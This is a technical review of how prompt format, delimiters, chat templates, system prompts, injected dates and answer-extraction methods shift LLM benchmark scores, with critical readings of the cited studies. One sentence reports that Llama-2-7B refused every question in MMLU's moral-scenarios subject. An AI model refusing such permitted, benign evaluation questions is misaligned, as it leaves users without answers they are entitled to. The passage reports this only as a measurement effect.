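He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, changed the layout of the entire prompt. They wrote the same instructions, examples and question as plain text, in Markdown (which marks headings with "#"), and in YAML and JSON, two notations for structured data. On MMLU, the two generations of OpenAI models did best with opposite layouts:

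| MMLU accuracy, per cent | Best layout | Worst layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 59.7 (JSON) | 50.0 (Markdown) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | 59.4 (JSON) | 50.7 (Markdown) |
| GPT-4-32k | 81.3 (Markdown) | 77.8 (JSON) |
| GPT-4-turbo preview | 81.2 (Markdown) | 73.9 (JSON) |

The size of GPT-4-32k's lead over GPT-3.5-turbo depends on the prompt format, which is an example of the model-by-prompt interaction. GPT-4-32k leads by 18 points when both models receive JSON and by 31 when both receive Markdown, so the choice of format can change the reported improvement by 13 points.

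He et al. conclude that GPT-4-turbo is more robust to layout than the other models. That holds for some of their programming tasks, but on MMLU its accuracy varied by 7.3 points, compared with only 3.5 for GPT-4-32k. They also report that the GPT-3.5 models gave identical responses to the Markdown and JSON prompts on only 16 per cent of MMLU questions. Responses that chose the same option but phrased it differently were probably counted as different, because a model that is right on 50 per cent of questions with one layout and 60 per cent with the other would give the same correct answer on about 30 per cent even if the two sets of answers were unrelated.

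### A single character between examples

Few-shot prompts usually separate solved examples with a line break. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters as the separator, including the line break, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They tested four open models on the multiple-choice tests MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

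| Spread over 30 delimiters, points | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

(Su and colleagues give 23.5 for Qwen on MMLU, which leaves out its lowest score, 40.1 per cent with the dollar sign.)

A few delimiters account for much of this variation. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored 65 per cent with the question mark and between 79 and 81 per cent with each of the other 29 delimiters. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 70 per cent with the line break and 59 to 62 per cent with the others. Few evaluators would put a question mark between two examples, where it makes the previous answer look like a question. The line break is the usual choice, and it was the most frequent delimiter in a public set of training conversations that Su and colleagues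 examined. Their results are therefore better evidence of how much accuracy a model can lose when a prompt departs from the usual format than of how much ordinary evaluations differ from each other.

Su and colleagues' largest spread on MMLU, 45.6 points for GPT-4o, needs similar caution. They could not get the label probabilities from OpenAI's interface, so they used a text-matching rule to extract the answers from written replies. GPT-4o scored 33 per cent with the question mark and 49 per cent with the colon. Without those two characters, its spread would be 17.6 points. They recommend the line break and the exclamation mark, which did well in the open models but gave GPT-4o below-average scores.

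They also write that the choice of delimiter can put any model in the lead. Their full results for MMLU don't support this if every model gets the same delimiter. Llama-3.1-70B comes first with all 30 delimiters, and Llama-3.1-8B never comes first among the three smaller models. The delimiter does change the order of Gemma and Qwen. Gemma leads by 7.7 points with the hash sign, and Qwen leads by 18.6 with the colon.

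The effect extends to ordinary text classification. On Banking77, a collection of customer questions to a bank, Su and colleagues replaced the category names with codes such as "class_00", so that a model could learn the categories only from the examples. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples.

One remedy is to name the delimiter in the prompt. Adding a line that says the examples are "separated by" a given character raised average accuracy on MMLU by 14.2 points for Qwen and by 2.9 for each Llama model. The Llama models gained 26 and 28 points on CommonsenseQA, but the original prompt for that benchmark had no introduction, so part of the gain may come from the new line also announcing multiple-choice questions with answers. The line did not always reduce the spread in accuracy across delimiters. For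 Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, the spread grew from 29 points to 46 because accuracy rose far more with some delimiters than with others.

### What happens inside the model

A language model converts its prompt into lists of numbers, called hidden states, and revises them layer by layer, then uses the last one to determine the next token. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier on the final hidden states of LLaMA-2-7B, and it identified which of ten formats the prompt had used with at least 98 per cent accuracy on every task they analysed. The hidden states that determine the answer therefore still contain information about the format, although this information does not necessarily change the answer.

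Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain when it does. Let *h₀* and *h₁* be the hidden states that two prompts with the same meaning produce at some layer, and let *y* be the correct answer's token. If the hidden states are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the rest of the model as a straight line near *h₀*, gives

log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log P(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

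The gradient ∇ log P describes how strongly, and in which direction, a small shift in the hidden state changes the log-probability. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality), so

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log P(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

up to the error of the approximation. If the right-hand side were close to zero, a change of template could hardly affect the answer. Liu and Chu measured both factors in eleven models with at most 4 billion parameters, using twelve templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank from the early layers to the later ones, but the distance between the hidden states grew from almost 0 to about 70, and the bound grew with it. They contrast this with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same category closer together through most of its layers. In their view, language models are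 sensitive to prompts because they don't cluster prompts with the same meaning.

The answer may change much less than a high bound allows. With a gradient of length 0.1 and a distance of 70, the log-probability could change by up to 7, a factor of about 1,100 in the probability, but it could also stay the same if the shift were at right angles to the gradient. The approximation is reliable only for small distances, and 70 may not be small. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1 before measuring distances but apparently did not do so for the language models. Some of the growth may therefore only mean that the vectors become longer.

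The paper offers two further pieces of evidence. The bound was higher in models that scored as more sensitive on an existing measure, but only within a model series, and each series had only two or three models. Removing the difference between the two hidden states at a chosen layer also reduced sensitivity. This confirms, as expected, that the difference carries the effect of the template, but not that a failure to cluster produces it.

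Liu and Chu used a regression to divide the variation in the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, between the template and the question. The template accounted for more of the variation than the question did in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. But a template can raise the logits of all four options equally without changing the model's choice, so this result does not show that the template matters more than the question for accuracy. Janeiro and colleagues observed such a shift when Spanish template words raised the probabilities of right and wrong options nearly equally.

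Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look instead at how words in the question work together. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" jointly mean a beginner, which neither means alone. Let *v* be the model's score for the correct answer, expressed as log-odds. To find the interaction between two words, the researchers mask one, the other or both, and calculate

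I(green, hand) = v(both words) − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(neither)

Larger sets of words have similar formulas with more terms. All the interactions sum exactly to the model's original score. Qin and colleagues computed the interactions for 50 open models on MMLU and ARC, with five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators.

When changing the template altered the model's answer, about half of the important interactions switched sign, between supporting and opposing the correct answer. At most 7 per cent remained stable in both sign and size. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" changed only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

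Across the 50 models, interactions were more stable in models that were larger, instruction-tuned or dense (meaning that every parameter takes part in each computation), and when the prompt included solved examples. The first solved example usually had the greatest effect. All four conditions mainly stabilised interactions among few words, while those among many words remained unstable.

That last difference may be partly due to arithmetic, because an interaction among ten words combines 1,024 scores, and small shifts in each can add up to a large one. The exact sum is not evidence about the model's reasoning, because any function of the words can be split up this way. If interactions shift but the answer stays the same, the shifts may cancel out harmlessly. The method can detect internal changes when accuracy stays the same, but it can't show whether those changes will cause errors on other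 questions.

### Ensembles and training on varied formats

Instead of looking for the best template, an evaluator can combine several. In a template ensemble, the model classifies each item once with each of *N* templates, and the program averages the probabilities:

ŷ = argmax_y (1/N) × Σᵢ P(y | x, fᵢ)

Here *x* is the item, *fᵢ* is template *i*, and the ensemble predicts the label with the highest average. Voronov and colleagues found that five templates were usually enough. On SST-2 with two solved examples, Llama-2-70B averaged 83 per cent accuracy with single templates, and the standard deviation was 14 points. Ensembles of five averaged 95 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Falcon-40B's average rose from 79 to 93 per cent. An ensemble of five requires five times as many model calls. Its score describes the model and the ensemble together, so a user who sends each text only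 once shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared template ensembles and three other remedies with ordinary prompts containing two solved examples. They tested eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks, using ten formats per task, and checked whether each remedy significantly reduced each model's average spread.

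Ensembles reduced the spread in accuracy across formats for four of the eight models, but they lowered accuracy, in some cases because one very bad format pulled down the average. Batch calibration, which corrects the label probabilities, reduced the spread for six models and raised accuracy for all eight, but it lost this advantage when 90 per cent of the items had the same label.

Sensitivity-aware decoding penalises labels whose probability is unstable. The program replaces random tokens in the prompt, runs the model again several times, and measures how much the predictions vary. It then chooses the label with the highest value of

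λ × P(y | x) − (1 − λ) × s

where *s* is that variation and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In a ranking by the Matthews correlation, a measure of correct classification that allows for unequal label frequencies, this method came last of the five (the four remedies and ordinary prompting), with an average rank of 4.3.

The fourth remedy was to fine-tune the model on the same content in many formats. Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy was well above that of the other methods, but the spread fell for only one model, rose for another and did not change significantly for six. The gain in accuracy depended on training data from the test tasks. With data from elsewhere, accuracy fell below that of ordinary prompting. Adding a penalty for giving different answers to two formats of the same item led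 to larger spreads and lower accuracy than training without it.

Su and colleagues also report that training on varied delimiters failed to make accuracy more stable, but their test left little room for improvement. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a public set of conversations, once with ordinary line breaks and once with random delimiters. The model's MMLU accuracy varied across the 30 characters by only 1.2 points after the ordinary training and by 2.2 points after the varied training.

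### Larger and newer models

Seleznyov and colleagues ran ten of their tasks on two much larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. On individual tasks, the spread for the larger models could still reach 8 to 10 points.

For these two models, they changed the ensemble so that each format's prediction counted as one vote and the most common label won, which doesn't require access to probabilities. This reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task and lowered the average spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points, without changing accuracy. A single bad format has less influence on a vote than on an average. Voronov and colleagues had rejected voting because it did poorly with many categories, but these tasks had only a few possible answers.

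Seleznyov and colleagues attribute the smaller spreads to model scale, but size is hard to separate from other differences between these models, such as training. The evidence within model families is mixed. Qin and colleagues found that interactions became more stable as models grew, but Llama-3.1-70B was no steadier than the 8-billion-parameter version when Su and colleagues changed the delimiter on CommonsenseQA. The scoring method also affects the spread. In all eight smaller models, accuracy varied more across formats when scored on written replies than on label probabilities. For Gemma-2-9B, the average standard deviation was 16 points with written replies and 1.5 with label probabilities.

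Later tests also found small effects in most strong models. *PromptPack* (2026), which describes a system that labels data for online recommendations, compared XML tags with a plain numbered list. It measured how well the labels predicted users' behaviour, using AUC, which is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for perfect ranking. The two layouts performed almost equally with GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, both scored 0.609 in the standard set-up, but XML scored 0.654 and the list 0.580 in a set-up that combined several passes over the data. Label accuracy could still have differed between the layouts, since AUC measures it only indirectly. A strict JSON wrapper carries a separate risk that a scoring program may be unable to read the reply, as *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found with Microsoft's Phi-4.

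*Brittlebench* (2026) covers stronger models but tests few changes to layout alone. Claude Opus 4.5 lost roughly 2 to 3 points when the researchers padded the prompt and 6.5 when they altered individual words. GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, had the largest losses overall. Both models date from 2025, and the effect of pure format changes on the strongest models of late 2026 is still unknown.

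## System prompts and chat templates

Two chat models can receive different inputs from the same prompt, because the software that runs each model adds that model's chat template. Some templates also add a system message. An evaluator who runs a model locally can print the final string to check the additions, but a company that serves a model over the internet may not show it.

### One message under two templates

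Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, print the templates of LLaDA and Dream, two models that write by filling in masked tokens over several passes instead of working from left to right. Suppose the user's message asks for the sentiment of the film review. The models then receive these pieces, from top to bottom:

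| Piece | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A marker for the start of the text | Nothing |
| System message | Nothing | A marker that opens a turn, the word "system", the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." and a marker that closes the turn |
| Before the message | The word "user" between two header markers | The opening marker and the word "user" |
| Message | The request and the review | The request and the review |
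| After the message | A marker for the end of a turn | The closing marker |
| Cue for the reply | The word "assistant" between two header markers | The opening marker and the word "assistant" |

"The same prompt" here means the same message, which is only one row of the table. Dream also receives a sentence the evaluator did not write. The models may also split the shared message into different tokens, because each has its own vocabulary.

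The evaluator can remove part of the difference by giving LLaDA the same system message or by replacing Dream's with an empty one, but the markers have to stay different. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* and chose not to equalise their system messages. They kept the developer's default where the template had one, as with Qwen2.5, and otherwise left the system message empty, as the developers of DeepSeek-R1 recommend. Each model then runs as its developer intended, but Qwen2.5 has a system message and Qwen3 does not, so a difference between their scores may come partly from the system message.

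### Missing, doubled and misapplied templates

Without its chat template, a model gets no signal that the user's message has ended and its own turn has begun. It may continue the message, for example by writing a second film review. Pecher and colleagues saw the same failure with minimal templates.

A template can also be applied twice, if the evaluator's program formats the conversation and then sends the result to a server that formats it again. The model then receives a user message that contains the markers of a whole conversation. In a milder version, only the marker for the start of the text appears twice, because the template and the tokenizer (the program that converts text into tokens) each add one. Neither mistake produces an error message, so a somewhat lower score may be the only symptom.

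A base model has a different problem. Its developers did not train it to take turns in a conversation, so it may not have learned how to use the template's markers. Zhong and colleagues applied LLaDA's chat template to both its base and its instruction-tuned version. With replies of 128 tokens, the base version solved 16.7 per cent of a set of school maths problems and the tuned version 70.4 per cent. With 256 tokens, the figures were 64.8 and 78.6 per cent. The base version could evidently solve many of the problems it failed in the shorter replies, but without a run that omits the template, nobody can tell whether the template contributed to those failures.

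Scores for the same model can also differ between evaluation toolkits. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked some of their scores against those of HELM, an established evaluation project. On a yes-or-no test of whether two database records describe the same thing, HELM had recorded 85.1 per cent for Llama-2-7B, but Desai and colleagues measured 17.6 per cent. Random guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the low score probably reflects unusable replies or a fixed preference for one answer.

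Several differences between the two evaluations could have contributed to the 67-point gap, so it can't be attributed to a chat template alone. HELM tested the base model, gave it solved examples, and always took the most probable next token. Desai and colleagues tested the chat version, gave it no examples, and sampled each token according to its probability. The gap was also much larger than the typical difference of about 7 points across the six multiple-choice tests that the two projects shared.

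### An answer format in the system prompt

Desai and colleagues measured the effect of a system prompt using Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people labelled as toxic or not. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, with zero, two and four solved examples. In half the conditions, they added a system prompt with the instruction to reply only with "True" or "False".

Nearly all replies were unusable when the prompt had neither the system prompt nor examples, and adding the system prompt made nearly all of them valid. Solved examples also made more replies usable, but even four examples yielded fewer usable replies than the system prompt alone. Accuracy rose with the number of examples when there was no system prompt and stayed about the same when there was one.

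Half of the examples were toxic, compared with 10.8 per cent of the test comments. Without a system prompt, the model's answers moved towards an even split between toxic and non-toxic as Desai and colleagues added examples. A model that called half of the comments toxic would misclassify at least 39 per cent of all test comments. With the system prompt, the answers hardly changed as the number of examples grew.

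This experiment shows that stating the answer format helps, but it doesn't show that the system prompt is the best place to state it. Desai and colleagues did not test the same sentence in the user's message, where it might have worked equally well. Their limit on reply length may also have made the failure look worse. In the main study, they allowed five tokens for multiple-choice tests, including Civil Comments. If the limit was the same here, a model that began with "This comment appears to be" would have run out of tokens before it gave a label.

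Accuracy is also a weak measure on this dataset, because a program that always answered "False" would score 89.2 per cent.

A system prompt can also conflict with the task. One of the benchmarks in the study tests whether a model treats social groups differently when the context justifies it. The system prompt that Desai and colleagues list for this benchmark instructs the model to choose a single option and to answer as though it knew nothing of anyone's protected characteristics. A model that obeys will do worse on the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, so the system prompt changes the task definition as well as the format.

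### Default and persona system prompts

Many system prompts give the model a persona, such as an expert in some field. Dong and colleagues compared six system prompts: the developer's default, three personas, a Python programmer, and a request to follow instructions carefully. Their test measures instruction-following, not classification. Each of its 541 cases has ten related prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. The model passes a case only if it meets the requirements of all ten prompts.

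The default system prompt usually did best. Some personas lowered the score by up to 8.2 per cent, and asking the model to follow instructions did not raise it. The effect also depended on the model. One persona clearly lowered Qwen3-8B's score but made little or no difference to Llama-3.3-70B's, so comparing the two under that persona would exaggerate Llama's lead.

The strict scoring rule magnifies small effects. A model that satisfies each prompt with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, passes all ten in 60 per cent of cases. At 93.5 per cent, it passes all ten in 51 per cent. A loss of 1.5 points on single prompts becomes a loss of about 9 points under this rule, so the effect of a persona on ordinary accuracy could be much smaller than 8 per cent.

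Evidence from a classification task supports the same conclusion. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU with six system prompts. One was empty, one was "You are a helpful assistant." and two cast the model as an expert or specialist in multiple-choice questions. The model scored about 67 per cent, and the standard deviation across the six prompts was 0.78 per cent of the mean, or about half a percentage point. None of the prompts gave the model a role unrelated to the task, as personas often do, and other models may respond differently.

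### The date in the system prompt

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mainly study the current date, a part of the system prompt that changes every day. The default chat templates of Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS insert the date above anything the evaluator writes. Qwen3's template does not, but the model could still give the date when the researchers reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that host models, so the host must have added the date to the prompt.

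To measure the effect of changing the date in the system prompt, researchers tested nine open models from five families, with 4 to 120 billion parameters. The system prompt consisted of the words "Current date:" and a date, and they ran every test once for each day of 2024. They scored the multiple-choice tests by label probability, which involves no random sampling of tokens. They also had a model check that none of the questions depended on the date.

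The accuracy gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.3 percentage points on MMLU, 1.5 on ARC-Challenge and 3.8 on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The overall average was 2.5 points. The largest gap was 6.06 points, or 12 questions, for GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA.

The MMLU gaps may also come from only a few questions. The paper lists the benchmark's full 14,042 questions, but seven of the nine published gaps are exact multiples of 1/285, as are all nine in a second experiment with solved examples. This strongly suggests that the researchers used a sample of 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. If so, a typical gap between the best and worst day of the year was six or seven questions.

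Like the spread over many formats, a range over hundreds of dates is large partly because of the number of settings tested. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, avoids this problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues calculated it for several influences on Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy:

| What changed | Settings tested | Coefficient of variation, per cent | Standard deviation, points |
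|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Every day of 2024 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Order of the answer options | 5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Number of questions processed together | 8 | 0.61 | 0.4 |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| Type of graphics processor | 3 | 0.48 | 0.3 |

(The last column applies each coefficient to an accuracy of 67 per cent.)

For this model, the best and worst dates were 2.1 points apart, but the standard deviation was 0.5, so two random dates would differ by only about 0.6 points on average. By this measure, the date matters about as much as the wording of the system prompt or the order of the options. Comparing ranges would have made the date look far more important than the wording, because a range tends to grow with the number of values. If the values are normally distributed, six span about 2.5 standard deviations and several hundred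 span nearly 6.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date has a larger effect than technical factors such as numerical precision. The coefficients are consistent with this, but a standard deviation estimated from three settings can easily be wrong by half, so the order of the lower rows is uncertain.

No date consistently raised scores across models. For two models on the same test, a given date moved both scores to the same side of their yearly averages 51 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. Almost all of the date's effect is therefore part of the model-by-prompt interaction. Using one date for every model makes a result repeatable, but that date may still raise one model's score and lower another's. Averaging over several dates would reduce this error.

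Changing the date in the prompt can reorder models with similar scores. When the date changed from 26 to 27 June 2024, GPT-OSS-120B overtook Qwen3-Next for first place on MMLU, and Llama-3.1-70B rose from fifth to third. Without a date in the prompt, the first two models scored 83.3 and 82.6 per cent, a difference of two answers on 285 questions. The choice of questions gives each score a standard error of about 2 points, so this lead would mean little even if the date had no effect.

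The answers that changed with the date were mostly uncertain ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the chosen option had an average probability of 84 per cent on questions where the answer was the same on every date, and 42 per cent where it changed. A slight change anywhere in the prompt can alter a close decision, which would explain why the date and the wording have similar effects. It also fits the small gaps on ARC-Challenge, where the models were more accurate. Accuracy without the date always fell within the range measured across the dates, so leaving it out did no harm. The researchers recommend removing the date from the template, or using one fixed date and reporting it.

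For tasks with written reasoning, the reported gaps are larger but harder to interpret. On school maths problems they averaged 7.8 points and reached 14.4, and asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step on MMLU also increased its variation. The models chose their tokens partly at random, but with a fixed seed, so the same prompt always gave the same reply. A different date slightly shifts the probabilities, so the model may choose a different token and follow a different line of reasoning, as it would with a new seed. Comparing several seeds on a single date would show how much of the variation comes from random token choice, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report such a test.

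They also tested GPT-5.1 on each day from 3 to 9 December 2025, with an empty system prompt and reasoning switched off. OpenAI adds the date on its own servers, so the researchers could not set it. Accuracy varied by up to 4 points, again on GPQA, where this is about eight questions. Two runs on the same day always gave identical scores, so random variation between runs is an unlikely cause, but OpenAI might have made other changes from one day to the next. The experiments with open models are stronger evidence because the date was the only thing that changed.

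### Scores from an API and from a chatbot

Evaluators usually test commercial models through an API, but most people use them through a chatbot website. The chatbot adds a system prompt, which the company may not publish. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions through both the API and the chatbot to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and asked every question five times in a fresh session.

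Scores averaged 3.4 points higher through the API than through the chatbots, with a standard error of 1.1. The average gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash with extended thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The chatbots were also less consistent. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.9 per cent through the API.

The models sometimes ranked differently through the API than in the chatbot. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense with two options per question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 in the chatbot. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52 across the benchmarks. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92 and 96 per cent, but 0.96 on a knowledge test with scores from 12 to 63 per cent. Small errors can reorder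 nearly tied systems, so the low correlation on MMLU is weak evidence of a real change in ability.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the hidden system prompts caused the gap by adding publicly circulated versions of them to API requests for five of the systems. Consistency fell from 97.2 to 95.4 per cent, close to the chatbots' level, but the average absolute difference in accuracy between API and chatbot barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Random variation would keep this difference above zero even if the API setup matched the chatbot exactly, but if the system prompts had a large effect, adding them should have lowered it by more than 0.1 points.

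The system prompt could still explain some of the gap, since the circulating texts may be incomplete or out of date. Several other differences could explain it too:

- The chatbot may run a different version of the model from the one with the closest name in the API, or send some requests to another model. A weaker substitute on some requests would lower accuracy and consistency together, as happened with GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, where both were more than 18 points lower in the chatbot.
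- The company may filter or edit the chatbot's replies, or use signals from the browser session that the researchers could not switch off.
- Subscription plans may matter, because the researchers used only one plan per company.
- Settings for randomness and reasoning may differ. Wang and colleagues varied these through the API for four models on two benchmarks, and accuracy changed significantly in only one of sixteen tests, by 2.2 points.

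Differences in timing and scoring are less likely causes. The researchers submitted each question by both routes within seconds and extracted the answers with the same program. They checked 1,280 of the program's decisions by hand and agreed with 98.7 per cent of them.

The size of the gap may also depend on their choice of questions. For six of the nine benchmarks, they used a set of 858 items that other researchers had selected from 28,659 as especially informative about differences between models. A small change in the input probably matters most on items where models differ, so the gap could be smaller on the full benchmarks.

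## Reading the label out of the model's reply

A model can pick the right label and still be marked wrong if the scoring program misreads its reply. Evaluators obtain labels in four main ways: they compare the probabilities of the labels, search the written reply for a label, restrict the model to valid outputs, or have a second model read the reply. If a method works with some templates and fails with others, measured accuracy varies even when the model's choices stay the same.

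### Label probabilities and written answers

Label-probability scoring usually compares the labels' probabilities only at the first token of the reply and ignores all other tokens. It therefore returns a label for every item, whatever the model would have written.

A program that reads the label from the model's first-token probabilities can record the wrong answer. If a chat model would answer a four-option question with "Sure! The answer is B.", almost all the first-token probability goes to "Sure". The program then has to choose among the tiny probabilities of A, B, C and D, and B may not be the highest. The program can also be wrong when the first token matches a label. If the reply is "A possible answer could be C", it would read the article "A" as option A.

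In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) measured how often the most probable first token was a valid label. On MMLU, this happened for 85.9 per cent of questions with Qwen-2-7B, but only 10.7 per cent with Phi-4 and 9.5 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. The labels' probabilities can still be informative when they are small. When the program compared only the four letters, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.1 per cent, but Gemma-2-9B scored 33.9 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

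Their remedy is to start the model's reply with the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and score the next token. Gemma-2-9B then scored 72.1 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 68.4, so a 29-point lead for Llama became a lead of almost 4 points for Gemma. Asking for a bare label in the prompt worked nearly as well for Gemma (70.2 per cent) but lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B from 65.1 to 58.1. Starting the reply did not always raise accuracy. On a test of moral judgement, for example, Gemma-7B fell from 77.5 to 64.3 per cent, although Cappelletti and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across models and benchmarks.

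Two studies compared the first-token choice with the answer the model then wrote. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested six chat models, and *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added Gemma-7B. Both studies told the models to give only a single letter and used a classifier trained on hand-labelled replies to read the written answers.

| MMLU, per cent | Questions on which the two answers differ | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
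|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

Gemma-7B is the weakest model in the table when scored by first tokens, but it beats the two smaller Llama-2 models when scored by written answers. Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:", so the first token was rarely its choice. Comparing accuracies also hides some of the disagreement between the two methods. Llama-2-7B's first token and written answer differed on half the questions, but its accuracies were only 6 points apart, because in many cases both were wrong, and in others the first token was right and the written answer was wrong.

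For models where the two methods often disagreed, written answers also varied less than first-token answers when the options were reordered. Wang, Hu and colleagues shuffled the options repeatedly and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if the model always chooses the same option. For Gemma-7B, the entropy was 0.87 with first tokens and 0.56 with written answers. It was 0.52 with both methods for Mistral-7B v0.2.

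The prompt template can affect the first token more than it affects the written answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B on a set of opinion-survey questions. When the prompt illustrated the answer format with a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C", the model's first-token choice was C on about 85 per cent of the questions. When the prompt had an instruction to start with a single letter and no dummy question, the first-token choice was C on 32 per cent. The written answers were more evenly spread.

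Reading the label from the text of the reply can also lower a score. Llama-2-7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so its written replies scored zero there. First-token scoring gave it credit for answers that a user would never have seen.

A wrapper that quotes another question can cause an error that is harder to notice. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a short note and a multiple-choice question, and asked them to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer correctly from the note alone, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D. On 118 of 120 items, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was one of those letters, and the five permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. The program still produced a forecast each time. Across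 three Qwen3 models, the forecasts separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.49. When the researchers started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62.

Guo and colleagues recommend checking the combined probability of the labels, the most probable token overall and the text that the model would write. Evaluators should also check that the labels begin with different tokens. Some models split " 10" and " 30" into a space and a number, so the probabilities for the first token can't distinguish the two labels. A low combined probability is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the measurement has failed. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, "True" and "False" had a median combined probability below one in ten million, yet comparing their probabilities predicted fairly well whether the model had answered a trivia question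 correctly (AUC 0.86). Pecher and colleagues also found templates that performed well even though the labels had tiny probabilities.

### Label bias and calibration

Even when the model answers with a label, it may favour one label regardless of the item. Zhao and colleagues describe three such biases in GPT-3, which tends to predict the most frequent label among the solved examples, the label nearest the end of the prompt, and words that are common in its training data. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter version labelled nearly 90 per cent of new reviews negative. On encyclopedia entries from 14 equally common categories, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

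Their correction, *contextual calibration*, measures the bias with an input that has no content. The evaluator puts "N/A" in the slot for the item and records the label probabilities. If the prompt were neutral, each label would get an equal share. The program then divides each label's probability for a real item *x* by its probability for "N/A":

ŷ = argmax_y P(y | x) / P(y | "N/A")

With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8 per cent probability of being positive and a 38.2 per cent probability of being negative. Suppose it gives a lukewarm review 58 per cent for positive and 42 for negative, which makes the uncalibrated label positive. Calibration divides each probability by the one for "N/A", giving 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the label becomes negative. With two labels, this is the same as raising the threshold for positive from 50 to 61.8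 per cent.

A badly placed threshold can make a good classifier look inaccurate. With another prompt, GPT-3 ranked film reviews well, but a threshold of 50 per cent produced many false positives. The best threshold was 68 per cent, which would have given 94 per cent accuracy.

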